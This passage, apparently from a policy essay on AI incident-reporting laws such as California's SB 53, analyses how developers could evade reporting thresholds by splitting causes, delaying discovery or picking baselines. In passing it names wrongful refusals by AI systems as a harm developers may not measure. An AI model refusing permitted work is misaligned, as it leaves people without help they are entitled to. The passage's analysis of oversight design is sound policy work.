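A company could stay below the threshold by splitting one failure into several. If 27,000 medical records leak through three related bugs, for example, it could report three causes with 9,000 records each. The regulator should therefore have the final say on what counts as the same cause.

A company could also avoid finding out about incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, which gives the company a reason to investigate slowly. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But even that wording doesn't cover a company that collects no data on wrongful refusals. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually have the best view of early warning signs and the least incentive to report them. A rule that depends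 on developers' data has to specify what they must measure and let outsiders audit the data.

The seventh item specifies a fixed baseline because a moving one would make the item almost useless. If the company compared each quarter only with the one before, distress could rise by 20% every quarter, more than doubling in a year (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), without triggering a report. The regulator should set the baseline, because a company could otherwise choose an unusually bad quarter as its starting point.

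Secrecy makes all of this harder to detect. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The public can also submit reports, but only about harms they can see.
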